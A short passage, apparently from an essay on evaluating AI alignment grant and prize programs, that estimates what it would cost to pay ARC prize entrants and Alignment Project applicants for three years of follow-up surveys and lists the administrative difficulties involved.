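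Paying 200 entrants $50 a year for three yearly surveys would cost $30,000, about 11% of what ARC spent on prizes. For the Alignment Project, paying all 800 applicants £40 a year for three years would cost £96,000, about a third of 1% of the total fund. The readers' time would cost extra. It would be harder to keep the list of applicants, get their permission to contact them, and make sure someone still has the job of contacting them after the people who ran the scheme have left.
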